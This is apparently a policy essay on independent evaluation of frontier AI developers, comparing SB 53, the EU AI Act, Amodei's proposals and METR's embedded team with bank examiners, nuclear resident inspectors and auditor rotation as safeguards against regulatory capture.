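Khan (2026) explained in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that such an audit can miss a great deal. The developer would write both the framework and the public report about its own conduct, and would decide what to redact. The auditor would check compliance with the framework, but not whether the report was complete or the redactions were justified. If a developer promised to monitor its AI agents only "where practical", it could monitor very few of them and still pass.

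Khan suggested that developers file a confidential, unredacted version with a regulator, and that someone other than the developer settle disputes about redactions. The filing would be easy to arrange in California because SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, already requires developers to keep the unredacted originals of their published safety documents for five years.

OpenAI also proposed that a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models before release. But the centre could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. Khan questioned whether the country needed a new industry of private assessors. She argued that with roughly five frontier developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent.

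The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would write testing requirements into federal law. Jefferson Public Radio reported that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, supported the bill and that Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had called for a committee vote in September. The November elections improved the prospects for AI legislation, but Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, warned that a strong bill would still face President Trump's veto. Overriding it takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin thought whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reporting might get that many votes.

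### The European Union's powers

A developer that signs the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agrees to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate its riskiest models. The developer finds these evaluators itself, and can do without them if the new model is similarly safe to one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception makes sense in a field this small, but it also gives developers a reason not to look very hard. The developer sends its safety report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and publishes a summary if needed.

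Under the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a model if the developer's information is insufficient, or to investigate a serious risk. It can appoint independent experts to do the work and demand access to the model, including its source code. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can restrict a model or order its withdrawal.

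Experts whom the Commission appoints have much less reason to please the developer, which did not choose them and cannot refuse to renew them. They also report to the Commission, which can act on what they find. But the Commission reserves such appointments for cases that already look worrying, whereas an embedded evaluator might notice something before anyone outside the company had reason to worry. The Act also provides for a standing scientific panel, which can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model. The Commission can renew the panel members' two-year terms, so the fixed term does not guarantee rotation.

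### What the accord has changed

The White House accord of 29 September covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to Associated Press. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. A signatory that hires a friendly auditor, or none, would break its promise without breaking any law.

The accord's clearest result so far is OpenAI's four November agreements, which the company linked to it. The accord had less to do with METR's team at Anthropic, because Amodei had already promised embedded evaluators. He has since welcomed the accord but argued that even one company's retreat from a voluntary commitment could endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

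### Going to an authority without the developer's consent

SB 53 already protects some employees of AI developers who report their employer to the authorities. It covers those whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may go to California's Attorney General or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The developer may not punish them for this or use a contract to prevent it. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel.

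Dana, the imaginary OpenAI engineer, knew that a colleague had switched off a monitoring tool for two weekends. SB 53 would protect her if safety monitoring was part of her job and OpenAI had promised the monitoring in its published framework, because the law requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. If she worked on billing and heard about the gap over lunch, she would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report suspected legal violations.

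If OpenAI had never promised the monitoring, Dana would need to show a danger of catastrophe. According to CalMatters, the law defines a catastrophe as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or damage. A monitoring gap might contribute to such an event, but she could struggle to explain how.

SB 53 also exempts employees' warnings from public-records requests, so a developer cannot use one to get a copy. In effect, the law already provides for a confidential report that the examined company cannot read, but it depends on an employee taking the risk of writing one. Evaluators who wrote such a report at the end of every contract would not draw attention to themselves.

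Outside evaluators have much weaker protection. An early version of SB 53 covered contractors as well as employees, according to another analysis for the California State Assembly, but the enacted provision covers only employees. The governor's experts wanted to protect contractors and former employees too. Even that might not help METR's team at Anthropic, because METR works there without pay and a court might not consider its staff contractors. A better law would explicitly cover evaluators.

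Evaluators, like anyone else, may also report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services under SB 53. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects individuals, including contractors and consultants, from trade secret liability when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official to report a suspected violation of law. But many worrying things inside an AI company break no law, and a developer can still end an evaluator's access after either kind of report.

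European rules are broader. The EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and it covers self-employed people and the staff of contractors as well as employees. It would still be hard to prove that a developer had declined to renew an evaluator's contract because of a report.

### Amodei's outline for legislation

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for a federal law. They cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on using AI to build better AI, and pacing the development of the most capable models.

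Under the third principle, every frontier company would have to give evaluators employee-like access. The evaluators, who could be government staff or members of government-licensed private organisations, would judge whether the company's safety practices and risk controls were adequate, according to Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation*. Amodei again pointed to bank supervision as a model. Business Standard's account mentions no limit on how long an evaluator could stay.

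The November outline answers an objection to Amodei's September proposal. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking law scholar at the University of Wyoming, had pointed out that bank supervisors can order a bank to stop an activity, while Amodei's evaluators could only investigate and report. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese report based on CNBC's interview, she thought the evaluators would look much like an internal compliance department if a company chose them, controlled what they saw and was free to ignore them. The November outline would let the government block a model's release and its training or use inside the company. The evaluators wouldn't hold that power, but they could supply evidence to an agency that did.

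Amodei also proposed that developers share key sensitive material with evaluators or regulators without necessarily publishing it, according to a summary of the plan in Hot Air's hostile commentary, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026).

Embedded evaluators would be especially useful for enforcing the speed limit. Under the limit, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Nobody outside the company could easily tell whether it had waited, because the work would happen on its own computers. InfoCom reported that Anthropic plans to try a voluntary 14-day wait, which would give METR's team a chance to learn how to check whether a developer has waited.

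Critics doubted the plan would work. Pankit Desai, who runs the security company Sequretek, told Business Standard that regulators could not enforce limits on a model's capabilities until someone worked out how to measure them. The blogger thezvi supported mandatory risk reports but thought a company could easily write one that satisfied the law and revealed little. He noted that Anthropic had written a safety framework for SB 53 in addition to the policy it actually follows. Representative Greg Casar wanted a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

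Hot Air repeated the complaint about evaluators' ties to Anthropic and added that a law requiring evaluators would in practice put Anthropic's associates inside its competitors. If the government licensed only today's evaluators, Anthropic's competitors could reasonably complain, but if it licensed anyone who applied, developers could look for the least demanding evaluator.

A critic quoted by Hot Air said that draft legislation from Anthropic would cover models trained with about a hundredth of the computing power used for today's leading models. If so, a rule requiring an embedded team at every covered company could quickly exhaust the supply of evaluators.

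### Whether licensed verifiers would sell leniency

Hadfield, one of Newsom's experts, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed a market of licensed private regulators in 2023. Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, has promoted a similar plan. The government would decide what outcomes it wanted, such as a very low chance that a model helps someone build a biological weapon. It would then license private organisations to work out how to test for them. A developer would choose one of these verifiers and receive some protection from lawsuits if it passed. A verifier whose clients failed to meet the standards could lose its licence.

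Governments struggle to hire people who understand frontier models, and a law that prescribed particular tests would soon be out of date. Under the plan, private verifiers could pay higher salaries and compete to invent better tests. Fathom's Andrew Freedman also argued that they would separate the facts about a model from the political decision about what to do with it.

Scholl argued in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that developers would choose the fastest and cheapest verifier, so verifiers would compete on speed and price and do only the minimum that the government required. He compared them to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate bundles of loans, and if an analyst refused to give a bundle the top rating, the bank could take it to a more compliant agency. The agencies also had government certification.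 They lost business immediately if they were strict, while the penalties for leniency came years later and never threatened their survival.

AI verifiers could face a worse version of this problem. Suppose a verifier has three of the five frontier developers as clients, each paying the same fee. If it fails one and that client leaves, it loses a third of its income within the year. If it passes a dangerous model, it may never pay anything, because the model may cause no harm or investigators may not trace the harm to a weak test. The state might also hesitate to revoke the verifier's licence if that left three developers without one. Scholl noted that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms for a similar reason.

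Customers also cannot be relied on to demand strict tests. A home buyer wants the house to meet the fire code because they will be inside if it burns, but a company buying an AI model may prefer a faster or less restricted one, since most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

The best reply is to let verifiers compete without letting developers choose between them. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) called for external evaluators. According to The Decoder, it proposed rating evaluators and assigning them to companies so that developers could not shop for a lenient one. Each developer would need at least one evaluator with no financial ties to it, a role Accenture could not fill for Anthropic. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) similarly proposed a central body to accredit and fund evaluators.

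Scholl anticipated part of this reply. After the financial crisis, reformers discussed assigning rating agencies at random, but he thought random assignment would destroy the incentive to innovate that made a market of verifiers attractive. It would if every verifier got the same amount of work regardless of performance. The incentive could survive if the agency that assigns the work gave more of it to verifiers that perform better, because they would then compete to impress the agency instead of the developer.

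But the agency would need to know which verifiers were good. Counting the problems each one reported would reward false alarms, and the agency would learn too slowly if it waited for disasters. It would probably have to re-examine a sample of their work, which requires some of the expertise that private verifiers were supposed to provide, but far fewer experts than writing all the reports.

Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was considering a different solution, an independent regulator that would vet models with input from industry. Having only one examiner would prevent developers from shopping around, but if it became too close to the industry, there would be no competing examiner to disagree with it.

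Amodei's position on lawsuits would also weaken the demand for lenient verifiers. He wrote that complying with safety rules should not protect a company from liability, whereas Fathom's plan would offer some protection. A certificate that provides legal protection is worth buying even if the test behind it is poor. Without that protection, a developer would still want a quick and cheap test but would have more reason to care whether it found problems.

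Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned in Jefferson Public Radio's report that companies tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law. Bauer-Kahan thought strong legal requirements could prevent superficial testing. A law can ensure that an examination takes place and its results reach an official, but a verifier with no reason to be thorough can meet both requirements and find very little.

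Rotation makes it more important who chooses the verifier. A developer that had to change verifiers every two years would have a chance to pick a lenient one each time, unless someone else chose.

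## Resident inspectors at banks and nuclear plants

The government, not the company, chooses the inspectors for American banks and nuclear power plants, and some of them work inside the same bank or plant for years. These inspectors are the closest precedent for embedded evaluators, and Amodei used bank supervision as his model.

### Who examines a bank

Three federal agencies supervise American banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, while the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) share supervision of state-chartered banks with the states. Each agency employs and pays its own examiners. Much of the money comes from the banks, through OCC fees and FDIC insurance premiums, but a bank cannot withhold payment because it dislikes an examiner.

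A bank can sometimes change its regulator by changing its charter. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved from the OCC to another fee-funded agency, the Office of Thrift Supervision, which Congress abolished after the financial crisis. Even public regulators can therefore face some of the competition for clients that Scholl feared among private AI verifiers.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) investigates federal agencies for Congress. As GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) explains, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) assigns a team to each large bank, and the team works either in an OCC office or inside the bank. Smaller banks usually get one full examination every 12 to 18 months.

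Under the Federal Reserve's *Commercial Bank Examination Manual* (2026), examiners may read all of a bank's books and records. A bank may not sign a contract that restricts what it tells the Federal Reserve. If examiners suspect that managers are not being fully candid, they test more of the bank's transactions. The bank also needs the Federal Reserve's permission to disclose what the examiners wrote, whereas an AI developer can restrict what its evaluator discloses.

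Banks also worry about leaks. In July 2026 the three agencies issued a joint statement on banks' most sensitive information. They kept their access to it throughout an examination and promised to notify banks of a data breach within 72 hours (Federal Reserve, 2026). To avoid collecting copies, examiners may read documents on site or on the bank's own systems, or use redacted or summarised versions, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). AI developers could protect many of their secrets in the same way. However, METR lacks a bank examiner's legal power to ask for the original if it distrusts a summary.

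### How long examiners stay

Regulators rotate who leads the examination of a large bank, while the same agency stays in charge. The OCC moves its lead examiners to a different large bank every five years, according to GAO's *Big Bank Regulators at Risk of Influence* (2019), and the Federal Reserve has a similar rule. The FDIC also rotates its examiners in charge. At small banks, it allows them to lead no more than two examinations in a row, according to American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*.

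The FDIC has no such limit for the case managers who handle its dealings with each large bank. They review examination reports and develop programmes to correct a bank's problems. Examiners at two banks told GAO about case managers who seemed biased or held informal meetings with the bank that may have been inappropriate. GAO recommended rotating case managers, but the FDIC disagreed. The recommendation was still open in June 2026, when GAO repeated it in *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026).

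GAO did not measure whether rotation makes examiners stricter. It based its recommendation on these accounts and on the reasonable assumption that long contact produces close relationships.

Thomas Curry, who led the OCC under President Obama, thought placing examiners inside banks was part of the problem. He planned to leave a few there and move the rest to regional teams that could study risks common to several banks. The New York Fed, the regional Reserve Bank that supervises many Wall Street firms, also planned to bring most of its roughly 200 examiners stationed at banks back to its own offices. But Financial Advisor's *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump* reported that the OCC's plan had been dropped and that few of the New York examiners had moved.

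Keeping examiners away from the bank also limits what they learn. *Supervision Matters* (2026), a set of conference slides from Columbia SIPA, summarises research in which examiners added information missing from public data, and added more when they worked on site or close by. A five-year limit is a compromise between gaining this knowledge and avoiding the friendships that come with it. AI evaluators would need a shorter limit because their field changes quickly; ChatGPT did not exist five years ago.

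### The next job

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Special Post-Employment Restriction for Senior Examiners* (2021) imposes a one-year cooling-off period on senior examiners who led the supervision of a bank for at least two of their last twelve months at a Reserve Bank. During that year, they may not work for that bank as an employee, director or consultant. Violators face a fine of up to $250,000, a ban from the industry for up to five years, or both.

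The rule excludes many examiners because it covers only lead examiners who spend more than 70% of their time on a single bank or banking group. An examiner who leads the supervision of two unrelated banks can join either of them immediately. A junior examiner who has spent years inside one bank can also join it immediately.

A broader check applies to every examiner who takes a job at a bank they examined in the past year. Staff who were independent of the examination review the departing examiner's work papers, normally within 60 days. They look for signs that the examiner went easy on a future employer, for example by removing a proposed warning without justification.

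The regulator can do this only if it knows where its examiners go. GAO found in 2020 that the FDIC had no process for collecting that information, according to regreport.info's *Report outlines risks of ‘regulatory capture’* (2020).

An AI evaluation organization could start reviewing its evaluators' work papers without a new law. For example, a colleague from outside METR's November project could have read the notes and drafts of the evaluator who was in job talks with Anthropic, and METR could have published the result. For the team now embedded at Anthropic, METR would need the company to let at least one reviewer through the information barrier around the team.

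### The pages a bank does not see

An FDIC examination report has an open part, which the bank receives, and a "Confidential – Supervisory Section" for regulators. Under the FDIC's *Report of Examination Instructions* (2023), examiners must use the confidential section to identify who controls the bank. If one official dominates it, they describe how that affects the board's independence. They may also note that managers were uncooperative, explain why a rating and the recommended action seem not to match, or leave advice for the next examiner. The Federal Reserve's reports on small banks also have a confidential section, according to an update to its manual (Federal Reserve, 2023).

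The confidential pages of a bank examination report are a working but limited example of reporting that the examined party cannot read. The main criticisms go in the open part, because a bank cannot fix a problem it does not know about. Examiners must also discuss tentative findings with the bank's management and let it respond. The confidential pages mostly hold context that would be awkward or improper to share with the bank. For instance, examiners keep apparent crimes out of the open part and recommend penalties in a separate memo.

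If the FDIC takes action against the bank, the examiners' confidential comments may become evidence at a hearing, so examiners must write only what they could defend under cross-examination. This discourages them from settling scores, but it may also discourage them from recording suspicions they cannot yet prove.

Two features of the confidential section in bank examination reports would suit AI evaluators. Every report has one, so a bank can infer nothing from its presence. The section also passes knowledge from one examiner to the next, so less is lost when examiners rotate. A METR employee rotating out of Anthropic could record which teams answered questions slowly and which records seemed incomplete, and a successor could start from those notes.

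### Federal and state supervisors taking turns

Federal and state supervisors take turns examining many small state-chartered banks. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues used this arrangement to compare the supervisors in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014). The schedule was fixed in advance, so neither the bank nor the supervisors could choose a lenient examiner for a bad year. Both supervisors rated banks on the same scale, from 1 for the soundest to 5 for the weakest. If a bank's rating tended to worsen at federal examinations and improve at state ones, changes in the bank itself were unlikely to be the cause.

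Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors, who partly offset this by upgrading banks more often. The average gap was only a small fraction of a point, because most examinations left the rating unchanged. But a single downgrade can matter a great deal, since a bank rated 3 or worse typically faces enforcement action. Banks also reported worse assets and higher capital ratios under federal supervisors, so the type of supervisor affected the banks' own figures.

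Although strict examiners can be wrong, more banks failed and fewer repaid government aid where state supervisors were more lenient relative to federal ones. Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the theory that state supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. Differences in concern for the local economy explained the gap in leniency better, and differences in resources explained some of it.

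The study compared institutions and did not test what happens when one examiner replaces another within the same agency. But it suggests a limit to rotating individuals. If a state agency is lenient with banks because it worries about local lending, a new examiner from that agency will probably work under the same priorities, while a federal examiner brings different ones.

Alternation also preserves knowledge better than ordinary rotation, because each supervisor returns for every second examination. METR and another evaluator could take turns assessing Anthropic every six months. If one were always more reassuring, readers would eventually notice, though it would take them longer than it took the bank researchers, because AI evaluators have no common rating scale and the models change between assessments. The lenient evaluator could also undo some of the strict one's work, as state bank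 supervisors did.

The Federal Reserve now relies more on state supervisors. Its *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Aiken and Williams, 2025) tells staff to rely as far as possible on the state agency's conclusions in years when the state leads the examination. This avoids duplicate work but gives more influence to the supervisors whom Agarwal and colleagues found to be more lenient.

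### Softening inside the supervisor

After the financial crisis, the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, why its supervisors had not acted sooner. He interviewed about two dozen people there for a confidential 2009 report, which a federal commission on the crisis later published. Staff described excessive deference to banks and a fear of contradicting their superiors. Findings went through so many rounds of internal discussion that compromise weakened them before the bank received them. These are firsthand accounts, but there are too few of them to establish how often this happened.

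Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, joined the New York Fed in 2011 and examined Goldman Sachs from inside the bank. She concluded that Goldman lacked a proper firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. By her account, her superiors pressed her to change this finding and had her fired in May 2012 because she refused. The New York Fed denied this and said it had dismissed her for her performance. Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published excerpts in 2014. The excerpts supported her description of a timid culture at the New York Fed, but they did not show why she lost her job.

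A court dismissed Segarra's lawsuit, as American Banker's *Fed faulted for failing to do more to prevent regulatory capture* noted. The judge reasoned that she had accused Goldman of ignoring supervisory guidance, not of breaking a law or regulation. Dana, the imaginary OpenAI engineer, could have a similar problem if OpenAI had never promised the monitoring that her colleague switched off.

This kind of softening still happens. Some FDIC examiners told GAO that managers had changed or deleted their findings without asking them. One examiner in charge did not discover that findings were missing until the bank was receiving the final report.

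A report hidden from the bank would not have solved this problem if the same managers had edited it. AI evaluators also have managers, who have to preserve a relationship with the developer. End-of-contract reports would therefore be more useful if each team member wrote one and sent it directly to the recipient, without needing management's approval.

GAO wanted managers to consult the examination team before changing findings, and the FDIC has since introduced such a procedure. Consultation carries some risk, because group discussion helped weaken findings in New York, according to Beim's interviews. It works better when examiners can put their disagreement on record, as they can at the OCC. But in 2019 GAO criticised the OCC for not requiring staff to record important conversations with bankers and for deleting some drafts. If an agency keeps only the final version of a finding, nobody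 can later see who softened it.

A finding may change nothing even if the inspector does not soften it. Supervisors identified many problems at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank from 2018, but took no enforcement action before both failed in March 2023.

### Political direction in 2025 and 2026

Public employment protects examiners from an angry bank but not from changes in government policy. In the October 2025 memo, Aiken and Williams told Federal Reserve staff to concentrate on material financial risks and spend less time on procedures and paperwork. Examiners must generally accept a bank's internal audit as proof that it has fixed a problem, unless they have rated that audit unsatisfactory. They also need special justification for reviews that compare several large banks.

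The argument for this is reasonable, since examiners who spend their time on paperwork may miss the risk that brings down the bank. But relying on internal audit is like letting a developer's own safety team certify that it has repaired its monitoring system. The Federal Reserve also planned to withdraw some earlier warnings that did not fit the new priorities, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Fed Moves to Drop Some Prior Demands on Banks to Fix Flaws* (2026).

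There are also fewer examiners. The FDIC lost 20% of its staff in 2025, according to American Banker's *FDIC staff reductions raise watchdog concerns*. The Senate Banking Committee's *Letter to Bowman re Bank Examiner Removals* criticized the Federal Reserve's announced 30% cut to its supervision division. Examiners have the same legal powers as before, but less time and encouragement to use them.

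### Inspectors who live near the reactor

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) normally stations at least two resident inspectors at each operating nuclear power plant. They are federal employees, although industry fees cover most of the NRC's budget. The NRC's legally binding rules give them immediate access "equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", subject to safety and security checks. Plant staff may not warn one another that an inspector is coming, whereas AI developers discussed having their own employees watch the evaluators at work.

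The NRC has long limited resident inspectors to seven years at one plant. It also restricts their investments in the industry and their social ties to the company. Regional managers visit to check their work, specialists join them for particular inspections, and residents sometimes inspect other plants. These visits offer some of the benefits of rotation without removing the person who knows the plant best. METR could arrange something similar if Anthropic allowed a colleague to join the team for two weeks each quarter.

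The NRC publishes its inspection reports, except on sensitive subjects such as security. The inspected company hears the findings before publication and can dispute them. It can also ask the NRC to withhold trade secrets, but the NRC decides. Anthropic and OpenAI decide for themselves what to redact.

Secrecy at nuclear plants mainly protects the people who raise concerns. A worker can take an allegation to a resident inspector without the company's approval, and the NRC tries to keep the worker's identity confidential. The agency may ask the company to investigate, but it first considers whether that would expose the worker. Federal law also forbids retaliation. If Dana worked at a nuclear plant, she could tell the inspector about the two weekends in the corridor, whether or not she was on an approved list.

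### What the inspectors missed at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole about the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Leaking boric acid had eaten through roughly six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick to hold back the high-pressure cooling water. The corrosion had developed for years while resident inspectors worked at the plant.

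The inspectors had clues that something was wrong. Boric acid had built up around the reactor, and rust particles were clogging air filters unusually often. In a 2004 review, GAO concluded that the NRC should have identified the problem but had incomplete and inaccurate information about the plant. The NRC regarded Davis-Besse as a good performer, so it inspected the plant less intensively. Its inspectors did not understand how serious the boric acid was, and the lid was difficult to examine while the reactor was running.

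The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, also misled the NRC about how thoroughly it had inspected the lid. It later paid a $5.45 million fine to the NRC and $28 million to settle a criminal case. The penalties came years after the corrosion, but they gave other companies a reason not to lie to inspectors.

Inspectors who are on site with full legal access may therefore still miss a problem. They must know what to look for and have time to pursue small oddities. A confidential report would have helped little, because the inspectors had not reached any conclusion to hide from FirstEnergy. Rotation might have brought in someone who asked why the filters clogged so often, but it might also have removed the person who remembered that they used to last longer.

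The NRC's managers also contributed to the failure. In late 2001 they suspected that plants like Davis-Besse might have cracked nozzles, and they considered ordering Davis-Besse to shut down by the end of the year, but they let it run until February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that a desire to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced the decision. The NRC's chairman disputed that conclusion. In both the inspector general's account and Beim's, the regulator's management was more accommodating than its technical staff.

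### What AI evaluators can borrow

The table compares the two kinds of inspector with METR's team at Anthropic, the AI arrangement that most resembles theirs.

| | Bank examiners | Nuclear resident inspectors | METR's team at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Public regulator | Public regulator | Nonprofit |
| Access | All books and records, by law | Like a plant employee's, by law | Like an employee's with some exclusions, by agreement |
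| Longest stay | Five years for many leaders at large banks | Seven years | No limit announced |
| Who decides what the public may not see | The regulator | The regulator | Anthropic, within agreed categories |
| After a bad finding | Warnings, orders or fines | Orders, fines or shutdown | Publication |

METR could copy several of these practices with Anthropic's cooperation. It could set a maximum stay for each team member, bring in visiting colleagues, review the work of anyone who leaves for a developer, and keep confidential handover notes.

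Copying the bank model would not give AI evaluators a bank examiner's legal powers. A bank that locked out its examiner would break the law, and the examiner would still have a salary and other banks to examine. If Anthropic ended METR's access, METR could complain publicly but could not force Anthropic to restore it. Bank examiners' confidential findings also go to an agency that can question the bank and order it to change. An evaluator's confidential report would need a recipient with comparable powers. The EU's AI Office comes closest, while no American agency yet has a bank regulator's authority over AI developers.

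Congress could create an agency to inspect frontier AI developers. Its inspectors would not need to please a developer to keep their jobs, but the agency would still need enough specialists to recognise problems and managers willing to pass on bad news.

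## Rotation and departure statements in financial auditing

Companies hire and pay the accountants who audit them, so a financial auditor's position resembles an AI evaluator's more than a bank examiner's does. An auditor who refuses to approve a company's figures may lose next year's fee. American law puts some distance between the auditor and the executives who prepared the figures. An audit committee of independent directors must choose and pay a listed company's auditor, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §78j–1*, a copy of the statute with a summary. But those directors serve the same company, so lawmakers have also limited how long an auditor may stay.

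### Changing the partner or the firm

A large accounting firm puts a lead partner in charge of each audit and has a second partner review it. Section 203 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires both partners to hand over to colleagues after five years. Rules under the act from the SEC (2003), the American markets regulator, allow some other partners seven years. Lead and reviewing partners must then stay off the client's audit for five years, and the others for two. The accounting firm can keep the client indefinitely, which Treasury & Risk's *A New Spin for Audit* (2011) attributes to heavy lobbying by the accounting industry.

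The European Union requires the audit firm to leave too. Article 17 of Regulation 537/2014 limits a firm to ten years with a bank, insurer or listed company (Better Regulation, *Article 17 Duration of the audit engagement*). Member states may allow 20 years if the company puts the audit out to tender, or 24 if two firms share it (FM magazine, *Mandatory audit firm rotation rules published in EU*, 2014). The firm must then wait four years before auditing the company again. Under guidelines from the CEAOB, the committee of European audit regulators, a shorter break does not reset the count of years. The United Kingdom kept the basic ten-year limit after it left the EU.

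| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Lead partner's longest stay | 5 years | 7 years, or less under national law |
| Lead partner's time away | 5 years | 3 years |
| Firm's longest stay | No limit | 10 years, with extensions to 20 or 24 |
| Firm's time away | None | 4 years |

Both kinds of rotation are meant to prevent attachment and bring in a fresh view. A partner who approved a doubtful estimate in the first year has a reason to approve it again in the fourth, because objecting would mean admitting a mistake. A successor has no such mistake to admit, but knows less about the business and may miss things the old partner would have caught. A new firm starts with even less knowledge than a new partner at the same firm, who inherits colleagues and files from the previous year.

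### Evidence on changing the partner

Nobody can observe audit quality directly, but audit adjustments are a close substitute. An adjustment is a correction that the auditor gets the company to make before it publishes its accounts, so outsiders normally see only the corrected figure. In *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, Lennox, Wu and Zhang used unusual Chinese data that recorded these adjustments and found that they were more frequent in a departing partner's last year before mandatory rotation and in the new partner's first year.

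Other evidence from China suggests that the benefit depends on local conditions. Bandyopadhyay, Chen and Yu (2014), in *Mandatory audit partner rotation, audit market concentration, and audit quality*, followed 273 listed companies and found better audits in the three years after a partner changed. The improvement was largest in provinces where the legal system was less developed and many firms competed for audits, and they found no improvement where the legal system was more developed.

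AI evaluation resembles those provinces in that few laws yet punish careless evaluators. But there are very few AI evaluators to choose from, whereas rotation helped most in a market with many auditors.

In the United States, partner rotation has had much less visible effect. *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017) used confidential data from the PCAOB, which inspects American auditors. It covered 3,333 clients of six large firms between 2008 and 2014 and compared each client with itself as its audit partners changed. The measures of quality included later corrections to the accounts, statistical signs of fraud, and faults that inspectors found in the audits.

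Almost none of these measures changed with the partner's time on the job. The one exception was that companies announced more corrections to past accounts in the two years after a change of partner. New partners may have been finding their predecessors' errors, but errors were no less common in the accounts that the new partners audited. The study was large enough to detect small effects, such as a yearly change in accruals equal to 0.07% of a company's assets. These accruals are the non-cash items that managers can most easily manipulate, like estimates of bad debts. The published version, *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, reached the same overall conclusion.

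A smaller American study was slightly less favourable to rotation. Kuang, Li, Sherwood and Whited searched 1.3 million company filings and found 171 partner changes clearly caused by the five-year limit. They saw no improvement after these changes and some evidence of more errors in the first year or two, but urged caution because errors were rare and the sample was small (reported in CPA Practice Advisor, *Should U.S. Broaden Mandate on Auditor Rotation?*, 2020).

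These results don't show that rotation is useless. Gipper and his colleagues had no comparison group of partners who stayed for 15 years, and five years may be too short for attachment to do much harm. American auditors also face lawsuits and inspections, which could keep an otherwise complacent partner careful.

Accounting firms also work hard to make the change of partner smooth. At large clients, the next partner often shadows the current one before taking over. At smaller clients, new partners spend extra hours on the audit in their first year. Fees fall in that year and recover later, perhaps because clients use the change to bargain.

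METR could adopt the audit practice of shadowing for its work at Anthropic. If it replaced two of its six evaluators a year and each overlapped with a successor for two months, the overlaps would add four person-months to the 72 the team works each year. Anthropic would have to give a seventh person access during each overlap. But replacing one evaluator could change the work more than replacing an audit partner, because each evaluator is a sixth of METR's team, while the median lead partner in the American data did only 4.5% of the hours on an audit.

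About four in ten partner changes in the American data came before the five-year limit. Gipper and colleagues set aside early changes with ordinary causes, such as retirement or promotion, and found that the rest tended to follow a year for which the client's accounts later needed correcting or inspectors had identified serious faults in the audit. Accounting firms apparently remove some partners whose work is poor. An evaluator's unexplained early departure from a developer may also be a warning sign about the evaluator's work or its relationship with the developer, so the public would benefit from an explanation.

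### Evidence on changing the firm

The best argument for replacing the whole firm is that accounting errors last longer under long-serving auditors. Research on 3,465 companies, summarised by CPA Practice Advisor (2018), found that errors went uncorrected about 2% longer for each additional year the audit firm had served, up to ten years. An error that lasted 22 months under a first-year auditor would last about 26 months under one in its tenth year. The Sarbanes-Oxley reforms roughly halved this effect. However, companies that keep their auditors may differ from those that change them, so the pattern does not prove that forcing a change would get errors corrected sooner.

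In 2002, Congress asked the GAO to study audit firm rotation. Large accounting firms told the agency that the first year of an audit would cost over 20% more than later years, because the new firm would have to learn the client's business. Nearly all the largest firms and companies it surveyed thought the costs would exceed the benefits. The accounting firms stood to lose clients they had held for decades, so their opinion of the benefits deserves less weight than their estimate of the first-year cost. GAO's *Public Accounting Firms* (2003) treated the extra cost as fairly certain and the benefit as hard to predict, and advised waiting to see how the 2002 reforms worked.

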